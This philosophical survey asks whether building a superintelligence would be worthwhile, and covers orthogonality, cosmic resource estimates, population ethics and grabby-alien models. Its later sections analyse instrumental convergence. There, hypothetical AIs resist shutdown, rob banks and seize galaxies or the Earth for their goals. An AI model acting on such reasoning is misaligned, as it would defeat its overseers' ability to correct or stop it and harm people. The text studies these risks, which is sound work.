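# Whether a Superintelligence Would Be Worth Creating: Resources, Competition and Cosmic Waste

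## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, but a growing number of companies intend to. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), they include research companies that exist mainly or solely for that purpose and established firms such as Meta and Alibaba. Whether anyone should build one is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one, because such a system might determine the future of humanity and of every resource that a civilization from Earth could reach.

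Whether a superintelligence would be worth creating depends on the alternative, which may be no superintelligence at all, one created some decades later, or one with different goals. Taking the risk of creating one now may be better than never creating one, but worse than waiting. The answer also depends on whether we count only the good of people alive now or the good of everyone who might ever exist.

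The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), criticizes writers who liken developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. People can stay safe by declining to play roulette, but humanity would still be in danger without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and other powerful technologies bring further dangers. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately. Waiting adds a small risk of death each day, but a more skilful surgeon may become available. The analogy is incomplete because the patient risks only one life, whereas a failed superintelligence could also prevent future generations from existing.

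Few participants in the debate argue outright that superintelligence should never be built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, call for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom reads even them as favouring building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### Basic terms

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at nearly everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with other people. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. The scientific community can do what no single person can, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect. Nobody can hold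 a conversation with it, for example. A superintelligence could run on a network of computers or on cultured brain tissue, and the definition does not specify its goals.

A singleton is a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine as examples, and says singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Being a singleton is different from being superintelligent, because a world republic could be supreme without any superintelligence, and several superintelligences could coexist without any being supreme.

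An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Someone saving for a piano wants the money and the piano as means to playing music, and may want the music for its own sake. It is less obvious what it means for a machine to want something. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* offers an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. The test does not separate final goals from instrumental ones, since a machine might gather resources from every starting position but want them only as a means.

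An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Extinction counts only if it comes early because, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. A catastrophe can also occur without extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) describes a future in which machines without conscious experience replace biological minds. Civilization might then be very rich and capable, with nobody to enjoy it. His definition covers intelligent life from Earth, not just *Homo sapiens*, so a gradual change of humans into something else is not automatically a catastrophe.

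### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. The name refers to a graph with intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. A superintelligence might devote itself to human welfare, or it might spend its existence calculating the decimals of pi or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. In Bostrom's view, we therefore can't assume that a vastly intelligent machine would acquire the benevolence and restraint that people often associate with wisdom.

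Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and an agent can use that skill to pursue any end. He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He therefore prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on another day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly for what he does care about.

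The thesis also draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every truth about goodness without being motivated to act on any of them. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong standing desire might override any motivation that beliefs about goodness supply, or an agent might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

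This is a claim about which agents are possible, and Bostrom allows small exceptions. A very simple mind has no room for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis does not establish how likely any of these agents are, or imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. Bostrom separately suspects that a goal like calculating the decimals of pi would be technically easier to build in than human-like values.

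*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis for trained systems as the claim that success in training a very capable AI does not guarantee that its final goal will be human welfare or the objective moral good. Greater capability makes an agent better at reaching its goal, whether or not the result is good. If the thesis holds, capability alone cannot make a superintelligence worth creating, and the case for creating one must also take its goals into account.

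Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through this argument. By definition, a superintelligence outdoes humans in virtually all domains, including ethics, so they argue that it would see that killing everyone for a trivial purpose is wrong and would revise the purpose. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), replies that an agent needs a standard by which to judge its final goal, and that this standard is the goal it currently holds. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead, will ask which choice leads to more paperclips. In most situations the answer is to keep its current goal, even if it understands that humans call its plan wrong. Häggström allows for exceptions,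 such as when a stronger rival threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the agent adopts a new goal.

Häggström also admits that his reply assumes stable final goals, which is partly what is in dispute. The reply would fail if three contested claims in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He is sceptical but thinks it would be imprudent to assign the combination zero probability. Even if all three were true, humans would be safe only if the objective morality favoured their survival. He credits Stuart Armstrong with a middle possibility, that the goals of superintelligent agents might drift over time towards a limited number of end points, which would leave designers some freedom to choose those goals, but not complete freedom.

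Heylighen (2026) raises a newer objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to the language models behind today's chatbots, because they learn human values and human knowledge from the same texts. If this is only an observation about one way of building AI, it does not refute a claim about all possible agents. His second argument is a stronger challenge to the thesis. An agent in the real world faces far more combinations of actions and consequences than any computer could check, a difficulty that philosophers call the frame problem. Heylighen argues that values help an intelligence pick out what is relevant, so one without values would have too many possibilities to consider. If that is correct, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty. But the argument assumes that the values guiding an agent's attention are also its final goals.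 An agent might instead use a rich sense of relevance only as a means to one narrow goal.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

If goals can vary this widely, whether a superintelligence would be worth creating may depend on which kind of goal it has. The main comparison is between a superintelligence that serves human ends, one that follows a direction in nature, and one with an arbitrary goal.

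The goals of a human-aligned superintelligence are what humans want, or would want after good reflection. In 2003 Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a machine whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to rebel. Its designers would not have to spell out every detail, because they could ask it to estimate how people would judge after long and careful thought. In 2004 Yudkowsky named a similar idea "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster, so far as their wishes would then agree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) includes the criticism that this idea treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding or too little time to think. It also matters which humans the system serves. Bostrom warned that the creators might build it to serve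 only themselves, and that even a well-meant system might bring about a "false utopia" that had permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

A teleological superintelligence pursues a direction that its advocates find in nature, such as growing complexity, intelligence or energy use, rather than human ends. Such a system would be worth creating only if nature has a direction and following it is good. Bostrom sees a long historical trend towards larger social organization, from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies, but finds no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures always push in desirable directions. *Against Coercion* (2026) concerns a related idea, in which the AI follows moral truth instead of a natural trend. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI that is a genuine moral agent would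 follow them whatever its designers wanted. It would have no reason to favour complexity or energy use unless these happened to be good.

The standard example of an arbitrary goal is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom introduced in 2003. It is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. It would threaten humans even if it didn't hate them, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources, and humans are made of matter it could use and might try to stop it. The example works with any goal whose fulfilment is worthless to everyone else.

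Bostrom imagined the goal as a design mistake by a well-meaning team, and such a mistake can look benign in advance. Heylighen retells a variant by Yudkowsky in which programmers ask a superintelligence to maximize human happiness. The machine measures happiness by smiling faces and fills the universe with tiny smileys. Some critics object that such stories make the machine too stupid. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a version of this objection, arguing that we should not assume without argument that a superintelligence would have so primitive a grasp of morality or instructions, since present language models already show considerable moral understanding and are less prone to exploit badly specified goals. The objection counts against stories in which the machine misunderstands its makers, but has less force if the machine understands them and does not care.

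### Whose good counts

Two people who agree about everything a superintelligence would do can still disagree about whether to create it, because they may disagree about whose good counts. On an impersonal view, the good of everyone who might ever exist counts. On a person-affecting view, only what happens to people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose counts. This excludes nearly everyone in the far future because, as Bostrom points out in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilizes which egg, and therefore who is born.

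Suppose humanity could create a superintelligence now, or wait a hundred years and so lower the total risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. On the impersonal view, which adds up all well-being, waiting is better. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a century's delay loses a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while a percentage point of risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation. Bostrom calculates that a risk reduction of that size would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

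On the person-affecting view, the same hundred-year delay looks very harmful. Almost everyone alive today would die during it and lose any chance of the cures and longer lives that a superintelligence might bring. If those lives could be many times longer than present ones, reducing the risk by one percentage point would not justify the delay, unless an attempt now would almost certainly end in disaster. But a catastrophe would kill the same people, so those who hold this view have to weigh deaths from old age against deaths from catastrophe. On Bostrom's account, a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being across all possible lives, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

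Bostrom's surgery analogy is a person-affecting argument. His 2026 paper covers only the interests of existing people and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so a reader who gives weight to future generations would have to redo the calculations before adopting its conclusions about timing.

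## How much the universe could hold, and what counts as waste

On an impersonal view, whether a superintelligence would be worth creating depends largely on how much good the future could contain. That amount depends on the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. Cosmic waste is the potential value lost when those resources lie idle, disappear or are used for things without value.

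### Bostrom's estimate of lost lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled the stars. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He supposed that an advanced civilization could build a planet-sized computer at each star and get 10⁴² operations a second from it, for a total of 10⁵⁵. He put the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second or less, and thought that simulating a person's surroundings would not add much. The computers could then simulate about 10³⁸ people at once. If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so that is roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

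Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate that leaves out simulated people. If about ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

The number of stars is the most certain of these inputs. The figure of 10⁴² operations comes from an unpublished manuscript on star-powered computers and assumes molecular nanotechnology that nobody has developed. Estimates of the brain's processing power vary, and the estimate for simulated people also assumes that they would have experiences. If they would not, only the biological estimate remains, and its figure of ten billion people per star is also an assumption. Both estimates assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably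 provide at least minimally good conditions.

The exact numbers mattered less to Bostrom than their huge size. If the computing estimate were a million times too high, the loss would still be 10³² lives a century. An earlier paper by Milan Ćirković had put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives a century or more, assuming that a civilization could make productive use of all the energy now going to waste. Bostrom found this too generous for a lower bound, since no known technology comes remotely close to doing so.

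### The reachable universe

The Virgo Supercluster is only a small part of the cosmic endowment. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord works out the limits of travel under the standard cosmological model, in which space expands at an accelerating rate. Because of this expansion, a light signal leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. The region within that distance, which Ord calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe lie inside it. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which supports the lower end of Ord's range. With that range, Bostrom's method gives room for 10⁴⁶ to 10⁴⁸ simulated people at once, or 10³¹ to 10³³ biological ones.

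The boundary moves inwards by about one light year every year. About three galaxies therefore slip out of reach each year, which is roughly one part in five billion of the total. Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, so those will stay within reach, but in about 150 billion years they will be the only ones left. By Ord's approximate figures, these shares of the galaxies now within reach would remain after different delays:

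| Delay before setting out | Share still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | 0.0000003% |

Slower travel would shrink the endowment much more than a short delay would. Spacecraft averaging a tenth of the speed of light could go only a tenth as far as light, so they could reach a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. Even that average is hard to maintain, because the expansion of space slows a coasting spacecraft relative to the galaxies it passes. A craft that only coasts could lose up to half its range.

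These limits also depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. In the standard model, its density is constant. If the density fell quickly enough as space expanded, the acceleration would stop and there would be no fixed limit on the number of reachable galaxies. If the density rose, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Ord reports that measurements fit a constant density but do not yet rule out the alternatives.

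In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that any civilization able to settle its own galaxy could also settle others. They propose sending out small self-replicating probes, which would land on planets or asteroids and use local materials to build factories and more probes. They assume that the replicator in each probe would weigh 30 grams, including its AI. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that produces more acorns, although a detailed engineering design for a replicator from 1980 came to 500 tons. Launchers at home would accelerate the probes, so each would need fuel only to slow down. At launch, a probe would weigh about 5 kilograms if it travelled at 99% of the speed of light and used antimatter rockets, or about 35 tonnes if it travelled at half the speed of light and used nuclear fission.

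Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe. Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, and at that rate, supplying the energy would take more than 20 billion years. The plan therefore depends on vast automation, perhaps including machines that take a planet apart. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform. They acknowledge that their fission rockets may be the least conservative part of the design, since a small drop in efficiency would greatly reduce the rockets' ability to slow down.

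### Four kinds of waste

A civilization could lose value from these resources through delay or destruction, by using them for valueless ends, or by consuming them as it expands.

Bostrom's "astronomical waste" is the loss from delay. He counts a star's energy as lost if nobody uses it while the star shines, but starlight may be a small part of the energy available. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilization that learned to exploit this could arrive late and still have most of the usable energy available. The main loss from delay would then be the galaxies that had moved out of reach.

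It might even be better to reach the galaxies early but wait to use their energy for computation, because the universe is cooling and erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures. After 500 billion years, the same energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computation as today. Ord treats this as an upper limit because hardware that works at such low temperatures may be impossible to build, and he notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned the strategy.

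Destruction can remove either the resources or everyone who could use them. If a catastrophe wiped out humanity before anyone settled beyond Earth, the stars would remain, but no one from Earth would ever benefit from them. The proportional loss would be about 5,000 times as large as that from setting out a million years late, which is why, on the impersonal view, Bostrom puts safety before speed.

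A civilization could also settle every reachable galaxy and still waste them all. A paperclip maximizer would waste them, and a society of machines that felt nothing might too. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, argues that only a conscious being can be better or worse off. If he is right, the amount of energy or computing power a civilization uses is a poor measure of the value it creates. Settling galaxies could even be worse than leaving them empty, because empty galaxies contain no suffering, and Gottlieb describes a growing number of arguments that settling space could create suffering on an astronomical scale.

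The remaining danger is that expansion uses up the resources it was meant to gain. *Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post inspired by Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, describes rival probes that try to outrun one another by burning much of the matter they pass.

### Whether value grows with resources

Losing half the reachable galaxies means losing half the potential value only if value grows in proportion to resources. Bostrom arrives at this proportionality by assuming that a happy life counts for just as much when many other happy people exist, and that a life in the distant future counts for as much as one today. He notes that someone could count meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty rather than just pleasure, as long as value still grows in proportion to the amount of these goods.

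Many goods instead add less value as they accumulate. The millionth symphony may add less than the first, and a second galaxy full of similar societies may add little diversity. Suppose value rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in resources. Counting from a single star, the Milky Way's roughly 10¹¹ stars provide 11 tenfold increases, while 10²² stars, in the middle of Ord's range, provide 22. Humanity could then achieve half of all possible value without leaving its own galaxy. Alternatively, value might approach a ceiling. The last column of this table supposes that the Milky Way alone would bring value halfway to that ceiling.

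| Resources used well | Value in proportion | Equal gain per tenfold increase | Value with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 0.000000001% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 galaxies of the same size | 0.000001% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Half the reachable stars | 50% | 98.6% | Almost 100% |
| All the reachable stars | 100% | 100% | Almost 100% |

If value levels off in either of these ways, losing half the reachable universe would matter very little, and so would a delay of millions of years. *Relativistic Colonization* leaves room for a view of this kind, on which the computing capacity lost in a race between probes would not matter overwhelmingly. But extinction, or a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips, would still be a complete loss, because humanity would lose its own galaxy along with the rest.

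Bostrom replies that his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of value keeps growing as a civilization expands, because that part soon outweighs the rest, however small it was at first. Suppose that a civilization filling one galaxy gets 99 units of value from diversity, which levels off, and one unit from the number of happy lives, which does not. If it expanded to 20 billion galaxies, the value of diversity might double to 198 units, but the value of happy lives would grow to 20 billion.

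This reply depends on the weights chosen. Someone might instead hold that the number of happy lives could never supply more than 1% of the value of the best possible future. On that view, losing half the universe would remove only about half a percent of that value through the loss of happy lives. Both people could say that the number of happy lives matters a little, yet they would disagree enormously about how bad it would be to lose distant galaxies.

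Theories of population ethics differ on the same point. Totalism adds up everyone's well-being, so if people are equally happy, value is proportional to their number. Its best-known difficulty is the "repugnant conclusion" that a sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Gottlieb does not think this refutes totalism. He doubts our intuitions about such cases, and he points to proofs that any theory of population ethics must violate some compelling intuition.

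Averagism instead judges a world by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Gottlieb argues that the far future still matters greatly on this view, because future people could far outnumber everyone before them and largely determine the average. But this effect also levels off as the population grows. Suppose 100 billion past people had a well-being of 1, and future people will have a well-being of 10. A trillion future people would bring the overall average to about 9.2. A thousand times as many would raise it only to just under 10. Averagism therefore gives a strong reason to want a good future, but not much reason to want one that fills billions of galaxies.

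### Whether anyone is harmed by never existing

Another objection is that nobody loses the lives in Bostrom's calculation. Gottlieb cites the philosopher John Broome, who argues that if living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But it could not have been worse for her, because she would not have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so leaving a galaxy empty is no loss to the people who might have lived there.

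Gottlieb answers that one outcome can be better than another without being better for any particular person. He imagines one world in which ten people all have severe nausea, and another with ten different people, only five of whom do. The second world seems better, although nobody exists in both. This is a good reason to doubt that all value must be value for someone in particular. But both worlds contain the same number of people, so the example does not show that creating additional happy people is good, or that there is any reason to fill an empty galaxy.

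He also considers a moderate person-affecting view, which gives some weight to creating happy people but less than to helping those who already exist. Even a small weight can matter when the number of future people is large. If there is a 1% chance that civilization will last another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁵. If each of them counts a thousandth as much as a present person, together they count as much as a trillion present people, over a hundred times the current population.

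On the strict view, the stakes depend on what existing people could gain. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if none of them would live long enough to use the resources of space, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. He called this a large disaster, but similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. He thought there might be at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Extra wealth seems to bring rapidly diminishing benefits today, and Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem to have dramatically greater well-being than many people with far less money. But advanced technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason why their value must fall off sharply.

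### If other civilizations would use the same resources

The calculations so far treat the reachable universe as empty. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that no other civilization will get there first. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate how likely it is that another civilization will. They model "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and give up territory only to other grabby civilizations. No new grabby civilization can arise in a region that another already controls.

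Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe. Evolution may have to pass through several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times longer. Unless planets around these stars are mostly unsuitable for advanced life, we would expect nearly all advanced civilizations to appear long after ours.

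Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a civilization that finds itself in empty space must have arisen before they arrived. Their model has three parameters. They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and how often grabby civilizations arise by assuming that our own date is typical of when they do. They infer the third parameter, expansion speed, from the absence of visible alien regions in the sky. If expansion were slow, we would have a good chance of seeing such regions. If it were close to the speed of light, the aliens would arrive soon after the first light from their region, leaving little time for anyone to see them coming. They find that once the speed is within about 25% of the speed of light, a civilization like ours is more likely to see no alien regions than to see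 some. They conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe. If humanity's descendants also became grabby, they would meet another such civilization in about 200 million to two billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. That is fewer than Ord's 20 billion by a factor of about 700 to 200,000, although the two papers count galaxies somewhat differently.

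Delay would also reduce our final volume more if we had neighbours. If they were closing in from every side as fast as we would expand, and we would otherwise meet them after 200 million years, waiting one million years would lose us about 0.75% of that volume, ignoring the expansion of space, compared with 0.02% in an empty universe. Even with these neighbours, waiting a century would lose us less than one part in a million.

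Hanson and colleagues describe their model as "plausibly over-simplified". It depends heavily on treating humanity as typical, and on the possibility of advanced life arising under conditions very different from Earth's. The lack of visible alien civilizations is also consistent with intelligent life being rarer than the model suggests. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilizations in millions of galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now. They do not try to settle why none has, but the possible explanations they mention include that intelligent life rarely evolves and that it tends to destroy itself before spreading. If intelligent life is rare enough, the whole endowment could be free for humanity to use.

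Aliens might also be expanding without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that we would see them, because machines might spread through space while producing only weak signals. An empty sky would then be evidence only against conspicuous civilizations. Ord describes how a civilization could even hide deliberately, by delaying any visible activity until the light from it would arrive too late to give advance warning. If that happened, we would not know how much of the endowment was still available.

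Galaxies that humanity leaves alone are not necessarily wasted, because another civilization might use them. If one would, humanity adds value by taking them only to the extent that it would create more value with them than the other civilization would. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* considers the extreme case in which other civilizations would use everything. Human expansion is then worthwhile only if humanity would create more value from the same resources than they would.

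Suppose a good human future would create 100 units of value. Suppose also that if we never left Earth, other civilizations would eventually use 90% of the same resources and get 80% as much value from them as we would. They would create 72 units, so human expansion would add only 28. If they created nothing of value, human expansion would add the full 100.

We have little basis for estimating how good an alien civilization would be. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that other possible settlers of space, including aliens and uncontrolled AI, might do worse than humans or their descendants. Humanity also has some influence over its own future and none over an alien civilization's, so people who want a particular kind of future have a reason to prefer that their own civilization survive. But the same subtraction applies to any superintelligence humanity creates.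 In the example above, a paperclip maximizer from Earth that took all the resources would create no value and prevent 72 units of it, so it would be worse for the universe than a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth and left the resources to others.

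## Why a superintelligence would want resources, and what is left for others

A superintelligence could try to take the whole cosmic endowment even if it had no particular interest in space. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't infer a system's final goals from its intelligence, but instrumental convergence would still let us predict some of what it would do, including how much it would leave for others.

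### From almost any goal to more resources

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off, and it would want more computers to run on. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks.

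The argument has four premises. The agent chooses the actions it expects to serve its goal best. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work) help with almost any goal. The agent gains more by acquiring these resources than it gives up. Nothing in its goal counts against taking them from someone else. If all four premises are true, the agent will take these resources, and it will prefer to do so quickly so that it can use them for longer and stop others from taking them first.

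Real systems may not choose so consistently. Omohundro expects advanced ones to become more consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep spending money to drive from one city to the next without ever being satisfied. Competitors could profit from this weakness, so a system able to rewrite itself would want to remove it before they could. Bostrom thinks this pressure is limited. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them, and avoids the effort of correcting them.

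Bostrom's version of the argument, in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that many intelligent agents will probably seek certain means because these raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Few people feel an urge to file their tax returns, but most have good reasons to do it, whatever else they want in life.

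Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence with no rivals would not settle for one good computer. It would have nobody to impress with its wealth, as humans often do, but expansion would take it very little effort. Once it had built and launched one successful self-replicating probe, the probe's descendants could do the rest. A distant galaxy would then be worth taking even if it helped only slightly.

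Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a related result about Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and receives rewards that depend on where it is. In a range of such environments, most ways of assigning the rewards make it best for the agent to stay switched on and keep its options open. Suppose one choice leads to shutdown and another to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three final states. If we assign rewards to these four outcomes at random, the best one will lie beyond the junction three times out of four. Turner extends the result to many agents that don't choose perfectly. But a theorem about most possible goals does not establish which goals engineers will produce, or that an agent that avoids shutdown would also settle galaxies.

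### Goals that seem to need less

The argument looks weakest for goals that an agent can fully achieve, that concern only one place, or that end soon.

An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could still have a use for a galaxy, because it can never be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones. Bostrom points out that it could always use more resources to check. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximizes its chance of success will keep checking as long as doing so has no downside for it. Turner retells a similar example by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, in which a machine turns the whole Earth into a computer to improve its chances of proving a mathematical conjecture. A modest goal is therefore not enough to limit an agent's use of resources. The agent must also be content with a good chance of achieving the goal, or have some reason to avoid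 the side effects of making more certain.

Turner proposes supplying such a reason by rewarding an agent for completing its task but penalizing it for changing its ability to pursue various other goals. This made agents more cautious in small simulated worlds, but he does not claim that it would reliably stop an AI from seeking power.

An agent whose goal concerns only the Earth might still want matter from elsewhere. Bostrom suggests that it could use this matter to build computers that plan better uses for the Earth, or to build defences around the planet.

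A deadline is a more effective limit. An agent that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a galaxy, or even from a power station that takes a year to build. Merely caring less about the future has a weaker effect. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate. Resources it would gain in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources it would use shortly beforehand to launch a probe to get them. When the time came, the launch could still be worthwhile. Very steep discounting might still prevent the first launch, since the agent would have to use resources immediately and wait years for any return.

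Bostrom limits his conclusion to agents that can expand easily and have no rivals of equal power. An agent with poor technology may do better to look after what it already has, and one that starts late may find every galaxy occupied. He acknowledges that we don't fully understand the strategic position of a superintelligence that is unsure whether others exist. It might suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence and adjust its behaviour because of that.

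### What the resources would buy

On Bostrom's account, a superintelligence could use extra resources to think faster and for longer, create additional lives, keep spare copies of itself and strengthen its defences. Much of this requires computation, which has a minimum energy cost. Landauer's limit gives the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information into surroundings at temperature T:

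E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, a hundredth as much. The Sun's entire output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at the higher temperature and 10⁴⁹ at the lower one.

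A computer can avoid many erasures by saving its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running its steps backwards. It still has to erase bits to correct errors and to clear memory for reuse.

Because the universe is cooling, the same energy will erase more bits later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, use this to explain why we see no aliens. They suggest that advanced civilizations expand early to secure materials and then aestivate, as some animals sleep through a hot season. The useful cooling will end in about 1.4 trillion years, at around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the accelerating expansion of space produces faint radiation at that temperature. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The Earth's mass, converted into energy then, could support more computation than the whole observable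 universe could if it were converted now.

In practice, the gain would be much smaller. At about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, a civilization the size of a galactic supercluster would need around 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because cooling any further would do little to reduce errors. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and a joule will then power about 300 million times as many erasures as it does today. To benefit, a civilization would have to defend its territory throughout the wait and stop its own members from using the energy early.

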